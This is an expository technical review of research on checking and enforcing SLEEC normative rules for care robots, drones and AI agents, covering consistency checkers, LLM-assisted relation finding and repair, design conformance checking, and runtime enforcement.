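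The last step turns the solver's output into a diagnosis. When there is no solution, N-Check traces the proof back to the rules, lists the ones it used and highlights the relevant clauses. For the redundant curtain rule, a lawyer sees that rule followed by "because of the following SLEEC rules" and the other two. For an insufficiency, the diagnosis is a short trace in which the concern arises even though the agent obeys every rule. For a situational conflict, the diagnosis combines a trace with highlighted clauses.

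### Nine case studies

Eight stakeholders wrote 233 rules for nine systems, including a tree-disease drone, a hospital triage robot, a checker of data-processing agreements and a system that monitors drivers' attention. The stakeholders were an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. They first reviewed the rules by hand, then went through the tool's findings with its developers and decided which were genuine.

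| Fault | Accepted as genuine | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | 0 | 0 |
| Situational conflict | 20 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 8 | 0 |
| Over-restrictiveness | 2 | 0 |
| Insufficiency | 38 | 6 |

Feng and colleagues give the total as 62 issues, although their results for the separate cases add up to 68 accepted and 6 rejected. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, give 40 for what appear to be the same 233 rules, so the exact number is doubtful. Most of the faults in the table were gaps in the rules. All six false alarms came from concerns that people had worded too generally. The stakeholders sometimes had to debate whether something was a concern at all, such as whether patients should be able to disconnect the sensors that track their health.

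The situational conflicts show why a careful manual review is not enough. Each involved two or three rules and arose only when two or three of the 20 to 33 measures took particular values. The driver-monitoring system had eight of the 20 conflicts, and its rules also excluded two of its main purposes.

LEGOS-SLEEC took between 20 and 46 seconds per case on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. SLEEC-TK was much slower, but the two programs check different rule sets for different problems. N-Check is fast enough to use during a meeting, which the stakeholders wanted to do. They said that skipping the manual review would have saved them at least 10 hours. They also asked for suggested repairs, which the tool did not offer. When they fixed the faults themselves, 60% of their changes were new rules and 10% were deletions.

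The stakeholders had no part in developing the method, but they were co-authors of the paper and there was no control group, so their approval is encouraging but not independent evidence that the diagnoses are easy to understand. They also found the early version cluttered, because its traces listed every measure at every moment. Kolyakov and colleagues removed the irrelevant readings and added an editor that catches spelling and type errors. Four people then tried both versions, and each resolved conflicts and insufficiencies faster with the new one. However, they worked on different cases with each version, and the new editor also completed code, so the clearer diagnosis may not explain the whole gain.

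### One rule, two meanings

N-Check and the tock-CSP method give different guarantees. SLEEC-TK searches all the behaviour of each pair of rules, within the numerical ranges the user sets. N-Check needs no ranges and checks the whole set of rules. It decides exactly whether a rule is redundant or vacuously conflicting, and whether the rules exclude a stated purpose or permit a stated concern. If it reports no situational conflicts, however, that means only that no rule fails the simpler test.

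The two methods also interpret some rules differently. When a response has no "within", the tock-CSP translation by Getir Yaman and colleagues lets the agent put it off forever, while N-Check requires it immediately. The curtain rule is redundant in N-Check only because the signalling rule, which sets no time limit, requires the robot to signal immediately. Under the tock-CSP translation, the robot could delay the signal, so the curtain rule would not be redundant.

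Tock-CSP and N-Check also treat repeated triggers differently. In tock-CSP, a rule does not start again until its current response has ended, whereas in N-Check every trigger applies the rule again. If F happens again six minutes into an eight-minute ban, the ban lasts 14 minutes in total in N-Check.

The third difference is that an active tock-CSP rule blocks events it mentions but does not currently require, which is how the drone got stuck between GoHome and SoundAlarm. N-Check lets both events happen at the same moment and would report no conflict. A team that uses both tools can remove the first difference by putting a time limit on every response, but it has to watch for the other two. Feng and colleagues cite such semantic differences as their reason for not comparing the tools' results numerically.

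### A smoke alarm and a refused call

Calinescu and colleagues apply both methods to ALMI, a prototype robot that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Its researchers chose the robot's tasks with prospective users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. Besides helping to cook pasta, it follows the emergency rules whose clash the pairwise check found. In normalised form, they are:

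```
when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes
when HumanOnFloor and humanAssents
  then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes
when HumanOnFloor and not humanAssents
  then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes
```

Let the user fall and refuse help at minute 0, so that the ban on calling lasts until minute 4. An alarm at minute s requires a call by minute s + 2. The robot cannot obey both rules if s + 2 ≤ 4, which means an alarm in the first two minutes after the fall. If the alarm sounds at minute 3, the robot can wait for the ban to end and call between minutes 4 and 5. (Calinescu and colleagues give the ban as three minutes in their discussion, but as four in the rule itself. A three-minute ban would cause trouble only during the first minute.)

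The one-minute ban they propose instead always ends before the call is due if the fall comes first, but it can end too late if the alarm comes first. Suppose the user falls and refuses a minute and a half after the alarm, and the robot has not yet called. The ban then runs until two and a half minutes after the alarm, but the call is due at two minutes. A robot that calls as soon as it hears the alarm avoids this conflict, but the strict pairwise test should still report it. Calinescu and colleagues give the smoke alarm priority in the controls that run on the robot, but the written rules do not include this priority.

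The second fault is that the rules are over-restrictive. An unconscious person on the floor cannot assent, so under the third rule they count as having refused. Calinescu and colleagues conclude that the robot can never call help for an unresponsive user. That is slightly too strong, because the ban expires after four minutes and the robot may call then. But no rule requires it to, and the rules do prevent the prompt call that the robot exists to make.

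The repair adds a measure, userResponsive, and makes a refusal count only if the user is responsive:

```
when HumanOnFloor and (humanAssents or not userResponsive)
  then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes
when HumanOnFloor and not humanAssents and userResponsive
  then not CallEmergencySupport within 1 minute
```

The robot now needs a way to tell whether somebody is responsive, for instance by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply. As with distress in the curtain rule, a later change does not count. If a user refuses help and passes out a minute later, the robot does not have to make a call unless it registers a new HumanOnFloor event.

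The repair also weakens the user's autonomy, which the ban was meant to protect. When a conscious adult refuses help, the robot now has to wait only one minute before it may call. The shorter ban applies to every fall, although it was needed only for fires. Keeping the four-minute ban and adding a defeater for a smoke alarm would have protected the refusal in all other cases. The checkers found the conflict, but they cannot determine which repair is better.

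### Relations that nobody wrote down

N-Check, like FDR, treats the names of events and measures only as labels. If one rule mutes a device's notifications when the battery is low and another sends the user a warning at that moment, N-Check treats the two events as unrelated, although people immediately see that the warning will not get through.

In a second 2024 paper, Feng and colleagues use a language model, GPT-4, to supply the missing relations. GPT-4 proposes, for example, that two events contradict each other, that one must happen before another, or that two measures cannot both be true. The prompt defines each relation and gives an example. It also requires a justification before each answer, which made the answers more consistent. The researchers also tried asking for confidence scores, but these looked artificial and changed between runs.

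A filter then removes suggestions that contradict one another. If the model suggests both that every A is a B, so that the two occur together, and that A happens before B, the filter drops the first suggestion. The filter cannot catch a false suggestion that is consistent with the rest, so stakeholders review whatever remains.

On the same nine systems, this process produced 103 relations, and a majority of the reviewers judged 53 correct. Accuracy varied widely, with 15 of 20 correct for the triage robot but only 6 of 25 for a system that helps self-driving cars give way to emergency vehicles. Reviewing the suggestions took 4 to 30 minutes per system. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so the error rate may now be lower.

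The 53 correct relations exposed 13 new faults, all of which the stakeholders accepted. Seven were redundancies and six were vacuous conflicts, a kind the earlier study had not found. Nine of the 13 concerned the triage robot. In one of the paper's examples, a rule requires that robot to examine a patient's state when it meets them, but a relation states that meeting and examining cannot happen at the same moment. N-Check reports a vacuous conflict because it treats a missing deadline as "immediately", and the suggested repair is to allow ten minutes. Under the tock-CSP reading, the robot could examine the patient later.

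A relation that wrongly states a contradiction creates a spurious conflict, which at least prompts people to look. One that wrongly states that two events are the same can make a useful rule seem redundant, and somebody may delete it. The most harmful relations exclude situations that do occur. If reviewers accepted that a user is never both undressed and distressed, the solver would ignore every trace in which the user is both, and would miss any conflict in those traces without giving a warning.

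Feng and colleagues also tested the whole process, from writing rules to repairing them, with two pairs of stakeholders. The pair who followed the five-stage method without the checker wrote 57 rules for a robot that supports people with dementia, and these contained 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies. With the checker, the pairs produced 26 rules for that robot and 28 for a lung-disease app, and at most three rounds of repair removed all the faults. Working with the checker took at least twice as long. Two pairs and two systems are too few to measure the benefit, but the faults in the 57 rules suggest that thorough elicitation produces more rules than people can check by hand.

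### Explaining faults and proposing repairs

The other use of language models comes after the check. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* presents SLEEC-LLM, which gives a language model the rules, their tock-CSP translation, the counterexample and a plain description of the agent. The model returns the names of the conflicting rules, a scenario in which they clash, the type of error and two possible repairs, each with a justification.

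Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology tried the tool on rule sets that each had four deliberate faults, with a limit of 25 minutes. Both groups fixed all four, one in twelve and a half minutes and the other in the full 25. They then swapped rule sets and worked without the tool, and each group fixed two faults before time ran out. Because both groups used the tool first, practice should have helped them in the second round and so does not explain the difference, but tiredness might.

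The participants said the tool made them more confident, although some of its suggestions contained syntax errors. These are easy to catch because the program rejects badly written rules, and checking the rules again will show whether a repair has left the conflict in place. But a repair that removes the conflict by dropping a protection will pass the check. For ALMI, deleting the ban on calling after a refusal would remove the conflict with the smoke alarm rule. N-Check could detect the lost protection only if somebody had listed calls against the user's wishes as a concern.

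## Checking a design against the rules and enforcing them in operation

A robot may break a set of rules even if the rules are consistent. Getir Yaman and colleagues check for this before anyone builds the robot, by comparing a model of its control software with each rule. Groups outside York have mostly worked on applying the rules while the robot runs.

### What conformance means

Developers first model the control software in RoboChart, a diagram language for robots. Its state machines specify what the robot does in each state and what makes it change state. A tool translates the diagram into tock-CSP, the notation already used for the rules, and FDR searches the result for behaviour that a rule forbids.

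The usual comparison in CSP requires every trace of the design to be a trace of the specification. Almost every robot would fail it, because robots do many things that a given rule never mentions. The rule that keeps the drone away from its base for five minutes after an alarm uses only two events, SoundAlarm and GoHome, so merely starting the camera would count as a violation. The standard remedy is to write each rule so that it leaves all other events unrestricted, but this makes it harder to check the rules for conflicts. Getir Yaman and colleagues therefore keep the rules as they are and relax the comparison. A design S conforms to a rule r if and only if

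∀ t₁ ∈ traces(S ; Stop) ∃ t₂ ∈ traces(r) such that t₁ ↾ α(r) = t₂ ↾ α(r)

As in the test for redundancy, only the rule's own events and the tocks count, and the rule's measures must have the same values in both traces. Stop, a process that does nothing, is included because a robot's program may end even though a rule never does, and shutting down should not be treated as a fault.

The design may read its measures in any order and may read others that the rule doesn't mention. Calinescu and colleagues explain that rules restrict what an agent does, not how it learns about its surroundings. For example, a rule about temperature doesn't require a robot to carry a thermometer if it can get the temperature some other way.

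Because the tocks stay in the traces, a missed deadline is a violation. Under this definition, a design that conforms to each rule separately also conforms to the whole set, so there is no need to check combinations of rules at this point.

### The drone that went home too soon

In the first state of its diagram, the drone reads the wind speed and the temperature. If the wind is not strong and the temperature is above 35 degrees, it starts its camera and begins recording. Every second it checks its battery and looks for people, and it sounds the alarm if it finds anyone. If the battery becomes critical while the charge is low, the drone flies home.

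This design conforms to the rule that requires an alarm within two seconds of filming a person, but it breaks the five-minute ban on going home. FDR found this counterexample:

1. The wind is light and the temperature is 36 degrees, so the drone starts its camera.
2. It detects a person and finds that its battery is not sufficiently charged.
3. It sounds the alarm.
4. One tock passes.
5. The battery becomes critical, and the drone goes home.

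Removing the events that the rule ignores leaves SoundAlarm, one tock and GoHome. The rule allows only tocks for 300 seconds after the alarm, so this sequence matches none of the rule's traces.

### Two failures in seven checks

The case studies used the rules left after the experts had removed conflicts and redundancies. Many of these rules referred to abilities the experts had imagined, so Getir Yaman and colleagues could check only two of the nine drone rules and five of the 16 dressing robot rules. One of the checked rules failed in each case study.

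The experts had by then limited the drone's five-minute ban to times when its battery is charged, and the design conformed to this version. But the design broke a rule for when the battery is critical. That rule normally sends the drone home, but requires it to sound an alarm instead if a person is nearby and the temperature is very high. In the design, the drone went home without checking again for people, so its designers would have to change the diagram.

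The dressing robot's failure involved two state machines running in parallel, one for dressing and one for monitoring the user. These are the relevant rules:

```
when UserFallen then SupportCalled within 1 minute
  unless not assentToSupportCalls
  unless emergency

when DressingAbandoned then {RetryAgreed within 2 minutes
  otherwise {SupportCalled unless not assentToSupportCalls}}
```

An engineer had also given the robot's calling routine a limit of one minute. In the counterexample, the user falls and agrees to a call, and the robot starts to make it. Then a dressing session is abandoned. The second rule gives the user two minutes to agree to another attempt and blocks SupportCalled in the meantime, as active rules do in tock-CSP, so the robot cannot complete the call in time.

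A domain expert agreed that one minute was too strict, and the proposed repair was to relax the engineer's limit. This seems to be the wrong repair, because the first rule, as printed, also requires the call within a minute, and a slower robot would break that rule instead. A person on the floor who has asked for help should not have to wait while the robot finds out whether they want to try the coat again. Adding a defeater for falls to the second rule would remove that wait. The pairwise check had cleared these two rules, apparently because the user can end the wait by agreeing to a retry, which the check counts as a way out even though the robot cannot make the user agree.

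The first rule has another problem. Getir Yaman and colleagues explain that it requires the user's assent except in an emergency. But "unless emergency" comes last and has no response of its own, so the rule requires nothing in an emergency. No conformance check could find this problem, because a robot that ignored every emergency would conform to the rule.

### Large models and unreliable sensors

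FDR has to explore every state the design can reach, and the number of states multiplies as the design grows, a problem known as state explosion. Ten yes-or-no measures have 1,024 combinations, and each further measure doubles the total. Parallel state machines multiply the number of states again. The conformance checks took 14 seconds for the drone and 863 seconds for the dressing robot, on the same large server as the conflict checks. Getir Yaman and colleagues did not test how the time grows with bigger designs, and they note that FDR is not optimised for timed models. They see more promise in theorem proving, which can establish a property without visiting each state.

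A successful check covers only what is in the diagram. The model treats every measure as correct, so if the camera misses a bystander, personNearby is false and a silent drone conforms. The dressing robot's model represents the physical work of putting on a garment as a single operation that takes a certain time. A neural network that detects distress appears only as its output. Existing tools can generate code from a verified diagram, which carries the checked design into the software but doesn't make the camera or the network more accurate. Engineers need separate evidence of how often each measure is wrong.

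### The 2026 lifecycle

Calinescu and colleagues make conformance checking the last stage of a lifecycle for AI agents. The lifecycle's second stage contains the entire 2022 process for deriving rules.

| Stage | Work | Existing support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Capabilities | List what the agent can sense and do | An informal list with use cases |
| 2. Elicitation | Derive the rules | The 2022 process and the SLEEC language |
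| 3. Well-formedness | Find conflicts, gaps and other faults | SLEEC-TK, LEGOS-SLEEC and SLEEC-LLM, all tried on case studies |
| 4. Implementation | Build the rules into training data and runtime guardrails | No named tool and no reported test |
| 5. Verification | Check the design for conformance | SLEEC-TK with RoboChart and FDR, tried on two designs |

In the first stage, the team looks for capabilities that raise concerns, such as a camera, and capabilities that a norm requires. For example, a robot that can tell when a patient is unwell also needs a way to alert somebody. The team can return to an earlier stage at any time, perhaps to add a sensor that a new rule requires.

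In the proposed fourth stage, developers would label situations in the training data as satisfying or violating each rule, such as falls in which the user does or does not give assent, so that the agent learns the difference. They would also install guardrails, software that monitors the agent's perceptions and decisions and blocks actions that a rule forbids. Because the guardrails are separate from the agent, developers could change a rule without fully retraining the agent.

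Calinescu and colleagues describe only one guardrail in detail, for the home-care robot ALMI. It blocks an emergency call after a fall unless the user assents or something more urgent happens, such as a smoke alarm. The revised rule forbids the call only if the user is both responsive and unwilling. As described, the guardrail does not check whether the user is responsive, so it would block a call for an unconscious person, a fault that the third stage had removed. This may only be loose wording, but it shows how easily this stage could go wrong and is a good reason to test the guardrails as well as the diagram.

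For the fifth stage, Calinescu and colleagues give an example in which ALMI's engineers have accidentally let the robot finish its current task before it deals with an emergency. The robot is fetching ingredients when the user falls. It gives up the errand after three minutes, and two more pass before it checks for assent and calls, which breaks the four-minute limit.

If the team cannot complete a stage, even after returning to earlier ones, it cancels the project. Stakeholders may fail to agree on the rules, a necessary capability may be impossible or too expensive, or the agent may no longer be useful once the team has removed the features that caused concern. Calinescu and colleagues call cancellation a positive outcome, but they give no example of a cancelled project. Cancellation also resolves the problem of stakeholders who never agree, since nobody then has to choose a default for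 the robot. However, a company that has already paid for four stages will be reluctant to stop at the fifth.

The lifecycle is meant for AI agents in general, but all of Calinescu and colleagues' worked examples concern ALMI. They also mention a telehealth chatbot that adapts its tone and content to a user's culture and disabilities, but for agents of this kind the lifecycle is so far a research plan. A chatbot has no obvious equivalent of HumanOnFloor, and detecting when a message counts as medical advice or as disrespectful would probably require another learned model.

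### Challenges after deployment

Some remaining challenges are practical. Consent may last for days or weeks, while a robot's sensors update many times a second, so engineers have to decide how often the robot should ask for consent again. They also have to link each abstract capability in a rule to particular pieces of software. A robot may also lack the computing power to recognise subtle differences between situations. Calinescu and colleagues suggest using detailed simulations of the agent and its surroundings, but nobody has yet formally linked such simulations to the rules. To make elicitation easier, they propose shared collections of rules for each type of application. They also want engineers to learn about norms and lawyers to learn what AI can do, because lawyers and other non-technical stakeholders often ask for things that cannot be built.

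Developers also may not know a user's preferences until the robot is in the user's home. Calinescu and colleagues cite *Norm-aware workflow adaptation for autonomous agents* (2025), by Partis and several of the York researchers, as exploring this problem. The agent would change its behaviour in response to signals about norms that it receives while running, so it must be able to recognise those signals. According to Calinescu and colleagues, how to do this without losing the guarantees from the earlier checks is an open problem.

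### A different meaning of "unless"

Researchers at the Gran Sasso Science Institute in L'Aquila, Italy, have done most of the work outside York and Toronto. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard and colleagues start from ordinary English. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" seems to imply that she stays away if she is in Rome. But a speaker can add that she may then attend remotely, without contradiction, so the implication is not part of the sentence's meaning. They therefore read "φ unless ψ" as ¬ψ → φ, and "in which case χ" adds ψ → χ. A rule with trigger C₀, default response O₀ and two defeaters becomes:

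- C₀ ∧ ¬C₁ → O₀
- C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ ¬C₂ → O₁
- C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ C₂ → O₂

Here the second defeater matters only if the first one also holds. In York's language it applies either way. The drone rule "when CameraStart then SoundAlarm unless personNearby then GoHome unless temperature > 35" shows the difference:

| Person nearby | Above 35 degrees | York | Troquard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | SoundAlarm | SoundAlarm |
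| Yes | No | GoHome | GoHome |
| No | Yes | Nothing required | SoundAlarm |
| Yes | Yes | Nothing required | Nothing required |

The difference comes from where the brackets go. Troquard and colleagues mention York's bracketing in a footnote as a possible alternative, and someone using York's notation can get the Italian meaning with curly brackets. The difference doesn't show in the curtain rule because the curtains open for a dressed, distressed user under both readings.

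The logic also has no deadlines. It derives an obligation to open the curtains, but a separate planner has to ensure that the robot eventually opens them. It treats "must open" and "must not open" as unrelated statements, so someone has to specify that they exclude each other before a solver can report a conflict.

In exchange, engineers can use standard software. Troquard and colleagues run the curtain rule in Prolog and in Answer Set Programming, two forms of logic programming, and show how a satisfiability solver could derive the same obligations. Deciding whether a set of rules implies an obligation is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, though it is easy for some restricted forms of rule. Prolog can also express relations between people, which York's language cannot. In one example, Ana holds number 3 in a post office queue and is willing to let blind people go first.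 The program calls Luc, who is blind and holds number 5, and thanks Ana.

Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard have since encoded SLEEC rules in Datalog, another logic language, so that robots can compute their obligations efficiently. In 2026 Mirani and colleagues added the rules to FRET, NASA's tool for writing requirements.

### Applying the rules while the robot runs

Two projects implement the Italian reading in robot software. In *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems*, Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026) turn each rule into a routine with several versions, one for the default and one for each defeater. The software monitors the robot's surroundings and switches to the version that applies. They implemented this for ROS, a widely used software framework for robots, but report no evaluation.

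*A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate enforcement program that runs alongside the robot's own software. The paper uses York's drone rule as its example and explains, as York does, that the rule requires nothing above 35 degrees. But the paper's code sounds the alarm at those temperatures if nobody is nearby.

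The same group describes building and testing the program in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026). A monitor converts sensor data into the conditions that the rules use, such as "too warm" for a room at 26 degrees or above. An enforcer then runs the rules as an abstract state machine, a mathematical model that a computer can execute, to work out the robot's obligations. Finally, an executor turns these obligations into tasks, which take priority over the robot's existing plans. Staff can load new rules without stopping the robot. A rule's response can contain several actions, which York's experts had wanted, and can delay an action by a set time.

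De Sanctis and colleagues wrote nine rules for a robot that helps diabetic patients with exercise and meals in a rehabilitation centre. They revised the rules after interviews with four academics who had published on SLEEC rules, all in fields related to computer science. They then generated 750 random combinations of conditions and fed them to the program through a small robot with simulated sensors and actions. The program chose the expected obligation every time.

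| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Average delay from a change in conditions to the robot receiving its obligation | 76.1 milliseconds |
| Longest delay | 104 milliseconds |
| Average time spent evaluating the rules themselves | 1.68 milliseconds |

A tenth of a second is fast enough for reminders and exercise sessions. In a further test on artificial sets of up to 60 rules and 1,200 clauses, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. It was still below about 300 milliseconds at 300 clauses, and the rehabilitation rules have only about 23.

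The perfect score is less impressive than the speed, because the researchers worked out the expected answers from the same reading of "unless" that they had programmed. The tests show that the program follows the formula, but not that the formula captures what the rule-writers meant. Under one mealtime rule, the robot reminds a patient to eat if they are not ready. If the patient is asleep, the robot wakes them gently, but if they are in REM sleep, it lets them sleep and informs the nurse. Under the last defeater, the robot alerts the nurse if the patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar). In the Italian reading, that defeater applies only if the patient is also in REM sleep, so a patient who is awake and at risk gets a reminder to eat instead. In York's reading, the robot would alert the nurse in both cases, which is surely what a clinician would want.

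De Sanctis and colleagues also tried one rule, about exercise, on ARI, a full-sized humanoid robot, which responded correctly. The ARI version does not yet implement time limits, so it could not enforce a rule such as ALMI's requirement to call for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm.
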